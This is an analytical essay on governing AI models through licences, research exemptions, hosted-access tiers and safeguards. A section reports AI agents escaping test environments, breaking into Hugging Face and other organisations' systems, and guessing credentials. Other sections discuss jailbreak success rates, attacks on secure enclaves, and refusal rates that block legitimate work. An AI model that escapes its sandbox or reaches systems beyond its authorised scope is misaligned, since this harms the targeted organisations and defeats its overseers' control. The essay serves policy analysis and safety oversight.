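Many open-source developers object to use restrictions even when the restrictions work. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, does not accept licences that discriminate against any field of activity, so a weapons maker must have the same rights as a hospital. McDuff and colleagues trace the conflict to the four freedoms of free software: to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it, and share modified versions. In 2023 the Initiative's director wrote that Llama 2 was not open source because its licence restricted use.

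This argument is partly about a name, but the practical objections are stronger. A programmer who combines ten components can comply with ten requirements to keep a notice far more easily than with ten different lists of forbidden purposes. Restrictions also reflect the views of whoever wrote them, and no public process corrects mistakes. BigScience's ban on medical advice would apply to a well-tested assistant for nurses as much as to a dangerous chatbot. Henderson and Lemley think blanket bans on medical uses could do real harm if many developers adopted them.

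Restrictions can also give regulators false confidence. When NTIA asked in 2024 whether open models could make AI less fair in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, Meta pointed to the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibits. Henderson and Lemley urge governments not to rely on such policies until a court has tested them, and would prefer that legislatures ban harmful uses directly.

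Supporters of restrictions can accept most of this and still think restrictions are worthwhile. Mitchell argues that a credible legal threat can deter people who read the terms and know that others could hold them to account. A large company may obey a doubtful clause because even winning a lawsuit would be expensive. Employees can also cite a clause when they object to a project. Henderson and Lemley mention a report that a prominent researcher left Google because it had trained a model on ChatGPT's output, although Google denied this. That clause protected OpenAI from competition, but an employee could object to a breach of a safety clause in the same way.

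Platforms also use licences to justify removing models. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face took down models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, including one named "XiJinPing Singing". Its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence. A platform can do this without going to court or proving that anyone owns the weights. The example may worry people who value satire, particularly since it was unclear at first who had asked for the removal.

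How much a licence helps depends on which users it deters. The earlier model of open release and checked use allows a rough estimate. In that model, ten uses in a million are harmful and do $20 million of damage each, and each benign use is worth $100. A licence costs almost nothing to attach. If it deterred just 5% of the harmful uses, it would prevent an average of $10 of harm per use, so it would be better than an unrestricted release unless it also deterred about 10% of the benign uses. The release would still do more harm than good, because the net loss would fall only from $100 million to about $90 million at best. If each harmful use did only $1 million of damage, the licence would prevent 50 cents of harm per use, and deterring even 1% of benign uses would cost twice as much.

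Use restrictions make more sense for models that could do serious damage, and they should be narrow enough that honest users can easily tell whether they are affected. Safety researchers are among the honest users most likely to be deterred. The Llama 3.2 terms forbid intentionally circumventing or removing safety measures, which OpenAI and Thinking Machines did to test their own models. Meta made no exception for good-faith research, so an outside researcher who did the same to Llama 3.2 would be breaking its terms.

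## Exemptions for research

Many other licences, and several laws, do make an exception for research. Researchers may need material from millions of owners, and no university could ask each of them for permission. Researchers also need to try things that would be reckless in a product, such as removing a model's safeguards to see what it can do. Recital 25 of the European Union's AI Act, part of the introduction that explains the law's aims, gives respect for the freedom of science as another reason.

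A court or regulator usually decides whether a research exemption applies by looking at what someone was doing when they collected the data or trained the model. This is a weakness, because a company can use the result years later for a purpose that would never have qualified, without making the original collection unlawful.

### Research-only terms

ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures, helped start the current boom in AI. Its terms of access allow only non-commercial research and education. But PyTorch, a free AI toolkit, offers models already trained on ImageNet, and programmers routinely build products on them. PyTorch's documentation warns that a dataset's terms may carry over to a model, and leaves users to determine whether their use is permitted. It is unclear whether they need permission, since someone who downloads only the model has not agreed to the terms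 for the pictures.

"Non-commercial" is also hard to apply. Creative Commons, which publishes the best-known licences of this kind, defines it by whether a use is "primarily intended for" commercial advantage or payment, so the same person can be a commercial user in one case and not in another. A company's researchers could obey the terms while writing a paper and break them once a colleague put their model into a product, and no outsider would see the difference. A consultant whom a city pays to test a model for bias may count as a commercial user, though most people would want the test to happen.

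### From LAION to Stable Diffusion

LAION is a small non-profit association in Germany that makes datasets for AI research. Its best-known dataset, LAION-5B, reached a commercial product within months:

1. LAION took image addresses and captions from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It downloaded the images, used software to check whether each one matched its caption, and discarded the poor matches.
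2. In March 2022 it published 5.85 billion addresses and captions, but not the images. The licence allowed commercial use. LAION recommended the dataset for research and advised against building finished products with it, but this was only advice.
3. Researchers at a Munich university and the company Runway trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on part of the dataset. Stability AI, a London company, supplied the computing power, which its chief executive valued at about $600,000.
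4. In August 2022 Stability AI released the weights to the public. It also sold access to the model through its own website.

Stability AI had helped to pay for LAION's computing too. In September 2022 the writer and technologist Andy Baio argued that companies were leaving data collection and model training to universities and non-profits, which made a copyright claim harder to win, and then using the results commercially. He called this "data laundering". Another of his examples was a video generator from Meta. Its training data included about ten million clips that Oxford researchers had collected, many with the stock agency Shutterstock's watermark still visible.

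One reply is that LAION was open about its data. Baio and the programmer Simon Willison could build a search tool for 12 million of the images because LAION had listed their sources, which OpenAI had not done for its own image generator. Because the dataset was open, Stanford researchers could also discover in December 2023 that it included links to more than 1,000 known images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version the next year.

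LAION replied that its dataset is an index to the web. Anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images again, and those copies need their own legal basis. Other defenders say there is nothing to launder, because companies may lawfully train on public images anyway.

The point about fresh copies makes "laundering" a slightly misleading word, because LAION could not pass its research status on to a company. But the company still benefits from LAION's sorting, and if researchers also do the training, it may never need to copy the images itself. In that case it receives only weights, which do not show where they came from.

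A British case shows how hard it can be to challenge a model's training in court. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that any training had taken place in the United Kingdom. In November 2025 the judge held that the weights were not an infringing copy because they do not store the pictures, so she never had to decide whether the training was lawful.

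### The EU's exceptions for data mining

The EU's 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations, and institutions such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
| For what | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Which works | Those to which the organisation has lawful access | Those that are lawfully accessible |
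| Can the owner refuse? | No, and a contract cannot take the right away | Yes, for online works by machine-readable means, for example |
| How long to keep copies | As long as research needs them, including for checking results | As long as the mining needs them |

A research organisation must be non-profit, put all its profits back into research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognises. It doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. Both articles permit copying for analysis, but neither permits publishing the copies, which is one advantage of publishing links instead.

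Under these rules LAION could ignore a photographer's refusal, but a company that later downloaded the same photograph in the EU had to respect it. Publishing links therefore allows modest late binding, because a photographer who objects in 2023 can still stop people who follow the rules from copying the photograph in 2024. img2dataset, a popular tool for downloading such datasets, skips images whose websites send certain machine-readable refusals, unless the user turns that check off. Refusals don't help once a model has been trained on the photographs, because users of a model like Stable Diffusion don't download them.

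### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, found that LAION had copied one of his pictures from a stock agency's website, whose terms forbade automated downloading. He sued LAION in Hamburg and lost in September 2024. The Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025.

The appeal judges at the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht accepted that LAION was doing research. The court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht*, describes making the dataset as methodical, verifiable work aimed at gaining knowledge later, which counts as applied research. Companies could use the dataset too, but this made no difference because no private company had a controlling influence over LAION.

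LAION could also rely on the general exception, according to law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*. The agency had written its refusal in ordinary language, which software could not reliably interpret in 2021, when LAION made the copy. The lower court had instead suggested that a plain-language notice might be enough because AI can read one. On the appeal court's reasoning, the same notice could become valid as software improves, which would make it harder to work out whether an old copy was lawful.

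The Hamburg ruling is not yet final. The judges allowed a further appeal because the questions matter well beyond this case (heise's *AI Training*). The Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026 (CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026)) and is due to give its decision on 17 December (Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026)).

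If the federal judges agree with the Hamburg ruling, whether a dataset counts as research will depend on who controls the people making it and hardly at all on who uses it afterwards. This test is fairly narrow, because Stability AI could help fund LAION and build a business on the results without controlling it.

The company's own steps may still be unlawful. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics, holding that the general exception covers the copies a developer makes while assembling training data, but not lyrics that a model has memorised. That case is under appeal too. If both rulings stand, a model could be unlawful even if the dataset it was trained on is lawful, and a judge would have to look at each step separately. Doing so would answer much of Baio's complaint, but only where someone can show that the model has memorised their work.

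### What the AI Act exempts

The AI Act regulates AI products in the EU, and Article 2 contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes any system or model that someone builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's model can therefore stay outside the Act for as long as research remains its only purpose. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before it goes on the market or into service. This exemption is temporary but much broader, since it also covers a company developing a commercial product.

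The Act does not define scientific research, but "sole purpose" is a demanding test. A model that biologists build only to study how proteins fold should pass. A commercial chatbot that helps the same biologists does not pass, because under Recital 25 general tools remain subject to the Act even when scientists use them. A model that a company uses both to study new training methods and to write code for its products would probably fail too.

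Article 2(8) depends on when a model reaches the market. The Act defines this as the first time someone supplies it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's examples include putting a model in a public repository, according to the law firm Freshfields. A system can also go into service when a company starts using it itself in the EU. According to Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, purely internal use of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) is generally exempt, as long as the model is not essential to a product or service and does not affect people's rights.

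These definitions cause trouble for academics, who usually publish their code and models with their papers. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who put their work on GitHub or Hugging Face may be liable under the Act. A university with no commercial interest can argue that it isn't engaged in commercial activity, and the Act also exempts many free and open-source systems. A laboratory with a corporate partner may be less sure that the Act doesn't apply to it.

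The Act handles a change of purpose better than the copyright directive. If research leads to a product, the exemption ends when the product goes on the market, and the supplier must then meet the Act's requirements. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text, shows no change to either exemption.

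### Why real-world testing is different

The research exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". A failed laboratory experiment mostly delays the experimenter's work, but a trial on real job applicants can keep them from getting jobs.

Article 60 therefore sets conditions for testing high-risk systems, such as software that screens applicants, outside a laboratory:

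- The developer submits a plan to a national authority, whose silence for 30 days usually counts as approval.
- Participants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, with an exception for some police uses.
- Qualified people supervise the test and can reverse or disregard the system's decisions.
- The test lasts at most six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- After a serious incident, the developer must report it and reduce the risk or stop the test.

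Here a named authority judges each use and can refuse it. The 2026 amendments widened the range of products that developers can test this way, and a new Article 60a lets national governments set up similar schemes for products such as vehicles.

All of this assumes the developer intends to test in the real world. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulation. This definition fits a trial of hiring software well, but it gives little guidance on a system that was supposed to stay inside the simulation.

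### Agents that left the test environment

The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 came from OpenAI, which disclosed that its models had left a test environment. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three other organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test by guessing credentials it treated as within the scope of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

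On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, cites a Euronews report that soon afterwards its AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal questions. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that they could open this month or slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked for information and is still assessing the answers. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

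Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as in service because it has escaped, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also thinks that Article 2(8) probably puts the breach outside the Act's reporting rules.

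An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. It has told Soares that developers of advanced models must manage serious risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run.

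Scannell's reading seems better for a model that nobody has released. Placing a model on the market means supplying it to someone, and breaking into a server is not supply. The laboratory comparison is a good argument for changing the law, but it does not show that the present text covers an escape. The statement about the whole lifecycle fits the exemption if it means that a company selling a model must also have managed its risks during development. It would then not apply to a model that the company never sells.

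The Commission may have a stronger case on other facts. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's technical report, which gives the "broadest confirmed role" in the breach to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. If models already on sale in Europe also took part, Article 2(8) would not protect OpenAI's testing of them. Companies also use unreleased models for ordinary work. Apollo Research sets out a case that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally or people in the EU use its output. On that reading, the Act could cover an internal model that does a company's daily programming, though probably not one that the company only tests.

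The uncertainty already affects what regulators learn. According to Soares, the Commission accepts that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape in May involving RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Küsters's reading would make such a report voluntary for a model still in testing. Experts who advise the Commission worry that many incidents go unreported.

The exemption removes only the AI Act's duties. Article 2(8) still requires testers to obey other EU law, and a legal non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, though OpenAI calls the suit meritless. But a lawsuit after a breach is a poor substitute for checking the test environment beforehand.

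### Possible remedies

One remedy is to end the exemption when the purpose changes. The AI Act ends it at the point of sale, which is too late for a company that gets most of a model's value from internal use. Lawmakers could instead end it when the model is first used for ordinary work. This would have little effect on most academics, since few use an unreleased model to run a business.

The same remedy could do damage in copyright. If LAION lost its exception whenever a company used its dataset, it would be liable for other people's decisions, and a careful university would stop publishing data. Independent safety researchers could lose protection because their work was useful, for example if a developer adopted their collection of dangerous test questions for a commercial product. Ending the exemption for the company alone would be safer, but Article 3 never covered the company.

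Attaching duties to later users avoids this problem. The AI Act already requires anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for respecting owners' refusals under Article 4, and to publish a summary of the training data. The policy is meant to apply wherever the model was trained. These duties fall mostly on sellers, so academics have to do little beyond keeping good records of where their data came from. Safety researchers who publish altered models would still need protection, because they could otherwise take on a seller's duties. This approach only partly helps photographers, because many of them refused too late or in a form that software could not read. It also doesn't address an escaped agent, which causes harm before there is a later user.

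Limiting who qualifies could address both problems, but the limits would need to be drawn carefully. Copyright law could deny the research exception when a company that helped pay for a dataset later sells a product made from it. That rule might have applied to Stability AI's support for LAION, but it would also apply to many ordinary university projects, because companies own much of the computing power that AI research needs. The exception is already of limited use in practice. Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) starts from the observation that non-commercial teams, including some in partnerships with companies, often choose not to rely on it, and examines whether fear of lawsuits is a reason.

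Limiting the exemption to universities would be worse for independent safety researchers. Many work alone or for small organisations, so they would not qualify, just as NIH's eligibility rule keeps some researchers from applying for genetic data.

The AI Act has the opposite problem, because Article 2(8) doesn't limit who qualifies. One of the world's richest companies testing a model that can break into computers gets the same exemption as a student testing a spelling checker. It would make more sense to limit the exemption by the danger of the test than by the type of institution. For example, anyone testing a model with strong hacking abilities could be required to notify the AI Office, keep the model off the live internet unless the office agreed, and report any escape. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin similarly suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict internet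 access until a company had fixed its safety problems.

Such a rule would affect almost no academic work. It would still affect independent researchers who study the most capable open-weight models, so notification should be quick and free, and regulators should require advance approval only for tests that need a live connection. Anyone could still download such a model and test it without telling the office, but the escapes disclosed in 2026 came from companies that regulators can find.

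## Hosted models: checking users and requests

A company that hosts a model can refuse one request and answer the next, or cut off a user it approved last week. Hosting comes closer than any other arrangement to deciding permission at each use, although companies still decide much in advance by sorting users into groups.

Ordinary access control checks a user once, for example when they open a file. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCON-ABC Usage Control Model*, proposed a system that keeps checking during use and can end the use partway through. Each decision depends on recorded information about the user and the file, on duties the user must perform, and on outside conditions such as the time of day. Use can also change the recorded information. If somebody has paid for an hour of music, the remaining time falls as they listen, and the music stops at zero. An update made after a use ends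 can't undo that use, but it can change the next decision.

AI companies now do most of this checking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers security professionals less restricted models. An organisation needs approval and normally has to let Anthropic retain its data. If it gives access to more people than its approval allows, all its workspaces lose access until the number comes down. For its GPT-6 Cyber model, OpenAI also requires requests to come from internet addresses on an approved list.

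### One request, several answers

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a working attack on a published flaw in a popular web framework. The same request, word for word, could come from a security engineer who wants to check that a repair has worked or from a criminal who wants to attack websites that haven't been repaired.

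The provider therefore checks the account first, to see whether the user has proved their identity and been approved for this kind of work. In OpenAI's current programme, approved users must also switch on the extra permission. Until they do, they are treated like any other user.

With an ordinary account, either a filter stopped the conversation or the model offered safer help, such as a tool to find vulnerable versions of the software. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The user then asked to run the attack against a live website, which the model declined even with trusted access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, did prepare the attack and tried it on the practice server. The published request doesn't show that the user owned the website. For GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI relied on its vetting of the user,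 the user's promise to stay within authorised work, and monitoring.

Classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers, do most of the automatic screening. Flagged requests are not always refused. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes having a less capable model answer instead and telling the user about the switch. Screening can also continue during a long task. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI encourages approved users of its coding agent to turn on an automatic reviewer, which can block a risky action before the agent takes it.

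Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic announced in June that it would keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find such misuse. Its security programme normally requires that people be able to review automatic warnings. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a user's access at any time, but an attacker who already has working code can still use it.

### Who gets verified access

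OpenAI started its verified-access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026. By April it was focusing less on what its models could do and more on who was using them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In August it divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue and Red tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic moved from one level of access to three in October.

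| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals | Does not loosen the newest models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, with specialised models | GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to break-ins, studying malware and confirming flaws | No default limit on users |
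| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks and building tools for them | 75 users per organisation |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Testing critical systems such as power grids | 25 users, and the US government helps review applicants |

Higher tiers require more proof. An individual applying for Anthropic's lowest tier shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A small security firm with no listing or accreditation in its field needs more to get Red Team Access: a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on the lowest tier in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has made the two-week target hard to meet. The published rules limit users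 per organisation but give no total for either programme, so it is hard to judge how much of the security profession the programmes reach.

Access for biologists is narrower and came later. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April. Eligible organisations worldwide could apply for access from September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). Academic laboratories at US universities have a separate route (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). OpenAI also sponsors access for vetted outside developers who build tools against pandemics (Buntz, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense*, 2026). A further tier lets vetted organisations use OpenAI's general models for biology (OpenAI, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*).

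*Made with Fable 5.1* announced the first participants in the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Participants use Mythos 5.1, the same model as the public Fable 5.1 but with safeguards designed for professional research. When Anthropic released the two, only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

These programmes are more like NIH's committees for genetic data than a check on each use. The provider judges the applicant carefully once and then screens that person's requests less strictly. Unlike NIH, it keeps the artifact and can watch what the approved user does with it.

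### Wrongful refusals and missed misuse

OpenAI tested its models on sensitive security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them on an ordinary account and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. Of the two specialised models available through Daybreak Red, GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%.

GPT-5.6-Cyber would wrongly refuse 5% of requests if they all came from authorised testers, but it would also assist with 95% of requests from an impostor with a Red account. The safety of the most permissive tier therefore depends almost entirely on how well users are vetted and monitored.

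The test consisted of offensive work that Blue is not meant to cover, so Blue's low score is less damning than it looks. Poireault (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, quotes a solution architect at the security company Illumio, who said that Blue solves the problem Hugging Face's security team had in July, when commercial models refused its requests. Blue may well solve it, since it covers malware analysis and incident response, but OpenAI's test doesn't measure whether it does.

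In biology, even an honest description of the work can look dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure developed from components of snake venom. To make a live vaccine, researchers have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, deliberately including questions that were very likely harmless as a safety margin.

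Anthropic reported that its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions on average. Biologists could have been interrupted far more often than that. If 2% of sessions concerned biology and the classifier interrupted every one of them, the total could still be under 5%. In August Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retrained it, which cut biology interruptions by about 85% in its tests. Most of the improvement was for people with medical or educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to a weaker model.

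A month later, Anthropic expected its cybersecurity safeguards to cause about 60% fewer interruptions per coding session. Part of that drop came from a policy change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in software, though not to build attacks on them. Outsiders need to know whether a lower refusal rate reflects a more accurate filter or a company's decision to allow more.

Missed misuse is harder to measure. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers tried 10,000 machine-written attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. If ten uses in a million are harmful, as in the earlier example, a filter with those error rates would stop nine or ten harmful uses and about 3,800 benign ones. Only about one alarm in 400 would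 be real, so anyone reviewing the alarms by hand would spend nearly all their time on benign uses.

In a bug bounty, testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. One outside partner made single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known tricks, and the model complied with none. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. Anthropic thinks preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before people use them widely.

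None of these tests measures the rate of missed misuse among real customers. A company probably couldn't measure it, because it can count only the misuse it finds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. This judgment at release depends on how well the company thinks it can judge later uses.

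### Resold access

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted models.

People who run an open model face no identity check, and those who buy resold access use an account that was checked under someone else's name. The provider may have verified an honest customer's documents while a stranger uses the account. False identities are also available in bulk. Anthropic says that companies trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts.

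Stronger sign-in makes it harder for a thief to take over an account. OpenAI requires individuals in Daybreak to have a physical security key, which a criminal can't steal by tricking someone into revealing a password. Programs usually identify themselves to a hosted model with a secret code called an API key. Anthropic makes these keys expire within seven days in its Defense Access tier and will stop accepting them there on 15 December 2026. A stolen API key will then be useless in that tier, but a customer who wants to sell access can still pass along a buyer's requests and send back the answers.

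Contracts and limits on use deal with willing sellers somewhat better. OpenAI bans approved users from reselling access or building it into products for customers. Anthropic lets a security firm use its models for clients after a separate application. In the simplest arrangement, the firm's staff run the model, and the client sees only finished work that the staff have reviewed. This leaves an identifiable firm responsible for each job. The limit of 75 users may also make large-scale resale easier to notice, since a small team would suddenly appear to be doing the work of hundreds.

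The National Cyber Security Centre added that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. For attacks like these, fixing ordinary weaknesses probably does more good than adding another identity check. Strict checks are easier to justify for abilities that attackers can't yet get from an open model.

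### Keeping control on someone else's computer

All these checks depend on the provider keeping the weights. But some customers need to run a model themselves, for instance because they can't send confidential records to another company. Engineers have tried three main ways to let them do this while the provider keeps control.

The simplest safeguard is to encrypt the weights and send the key only to approved users. This protects the weights if the file is lost or stolen. But an ordinary processor can't run the model until the weights are decrypted, so this safeguard relies on approved users not copying them at that point. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they have been far too slow for everyday use of large language models.

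A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that even its owner is not supposed to be able to read. With an enclave, a developer could control access as follows:

1. The customer's computer starts approved software inside the enclave.
2. The chip produces a signed report of what is running there, a step called remote attestation.
3. The developer checks the report and sends the key to the weights only if the software is the approved version.
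4. The software screens each request and asks for a new key every day, so the developer can end access by not sending one.

This could come close to usage control on a customer's own machine. It works only if the chip's maker is trustworthy, the approved software has no serious flaws, and the customer can't break into the hardware. Speed is no longer a great obstacle. Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model requests on a high-end processor in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*.

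The hardware is the weaker point. *TEE.fail* (2025) describes a device, built for less than $1,000, that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The device extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD systems, which made it possible to forge the signed reports a developer would rely on, including those for Nvidia's protected processors. The attack requires physical access to the machine. A guarded data centre offers some protection against this, but a customer who keeps the machine in their own building already has that access.

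*OML* (2024), a paper linked to the AI company Sentient, sets a more ambitious goal. The name stands for open, monetizable and loyal. Anyone could download a model's weights, but they would work properly only with the owner's permission for each use. The first working version only helps the owner detect and penalize unauthorized use. Before releasing a model, its owner trains it to give particular answers to secret questions. If the owner suspects that an online service is using the model without permission, they can ask the service those questions, and its operator can lose a deposit if the answers match.

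This assumes that the owner can find the service and query it, and that the operator has something to lose. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 such questions and answers into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without making it noticeably worse. The method could help a developer collect unpaid fees, but it would not stop a criminal who runs the model in private, because the owner could not query it.

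For now, these methods suit customers who have good reasons to obey, such as a hospital that would lose its licence and reputation if it extracted the weights. They are a poor basis for giving a dangerous model to anyone the developer would not trust with an ordinary copy.

### Who checks the provider?

A provider that can refuse any request has great power over other people's work. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined six leading developers and interviewed outside researchers. They found that developers controlled who could study their models and could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less. Some had terms allowing them to suspend researchers for testing a model's safeguards, and few offered an adequate appeal.

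According to an early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. It also considers whether somebody could force an applicant to hand over its access. These concerns are sensible, but acting on them means that a private company makes a political decision about which countries' institutions are safe to equip.

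Governments can also influence which customers are approved. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted a new model to government-approved customers at President Trump's request, two weeks after a government order had led Anthropic to take two models offline (Winnipeg Free Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). A foreign hospital that relies on a hosted model therefore depends partly on US government decisions.

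Screening also requires people or software to examine private work. A company investigating a break-in, for example, may have to send evidence that contains its customers' data. Anthropic says it logs every time staff view the traffic it retains, deletes nearly all of that traffic after 30 days, and doesn't use it to train new models. It has also designed a system that leaves the data in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, has the customer do any human review.

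That addresses the fear that Anthropic will read confidential files well. It works less well against a dishonest customer, who would be reviewing its own misuse, so catching that misuse would depend more on the automatic detection. The system was not yet ready when Anthropic introduced it in September, and in the meantime eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 without any data retention. This gave those customers more privacy but made Anthropic less likely to notice an attack spread over many requests.

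Unclear thresholds are easier to improve. In 2024 Kembery and Reed complained that OpenAI's safety framework would restrict dangerous models to trusted parties without defining a trusted party. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now publish who can apply and what evidence applicants need. The rules for losing access are much vaguer, and Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access at its "sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies.

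Companies can reasonably keep a filter's exact boundaries secret, because an attacker could use them to word a request that gets past it. They can still publish how many suspensions they reverse and how often the filter wrongly stops users, with separate rates for virologists and security testers. These figures would be more useful than an average across all sessions and would help an attacker very little.

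Anthropic lets a rejected applicant try again after seven days. This helps someone who forgot a document more than someone the company misunderstood, since the same company decides again. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend a faster appeal for researchers, cheaper access for those who can't afford large tests, and safe harbours, which are promises not to punish or sue people who test a model in good faith. They also want developers to say clearly when a model or its filters change. A researcher who measured Fable 5's biology refusals in July would have got very different results under the same product name after the August update.

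Their most ambitious proposal is for policymakers to set up an independent body to run a researcher access scheme. With no product to protect, the body could admit a critic whom a developer would rather exclude. But some of the work would be dangerous, so it would need enough expertise to recognise an unsafe project and enough staff to decide quickly. Guaranteed access would also make a false university affiliation more valuable to an attacker, so the body would probably have to check researchers about as carefully as the companies now check security firms.

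## Laws that act on publication and laws that act on use

Governments can overrule a provider's choice of users. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny every foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

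The next day the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, offered its subscribers a new model, GLM-5.2. It published the weights on 16 June, as Willison (2026) recounts in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. The licence, Zhipu AI's *MIT License* (2026), gives permission to "any person obtaining a copy". By 17 June nine companies were offering the model through OpenRouter, which passes requests to companies that host models. If the Chinese government had then ordered Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.2, Z.ai could have closed its own service, but companies elsewhere could have kept offering the model.

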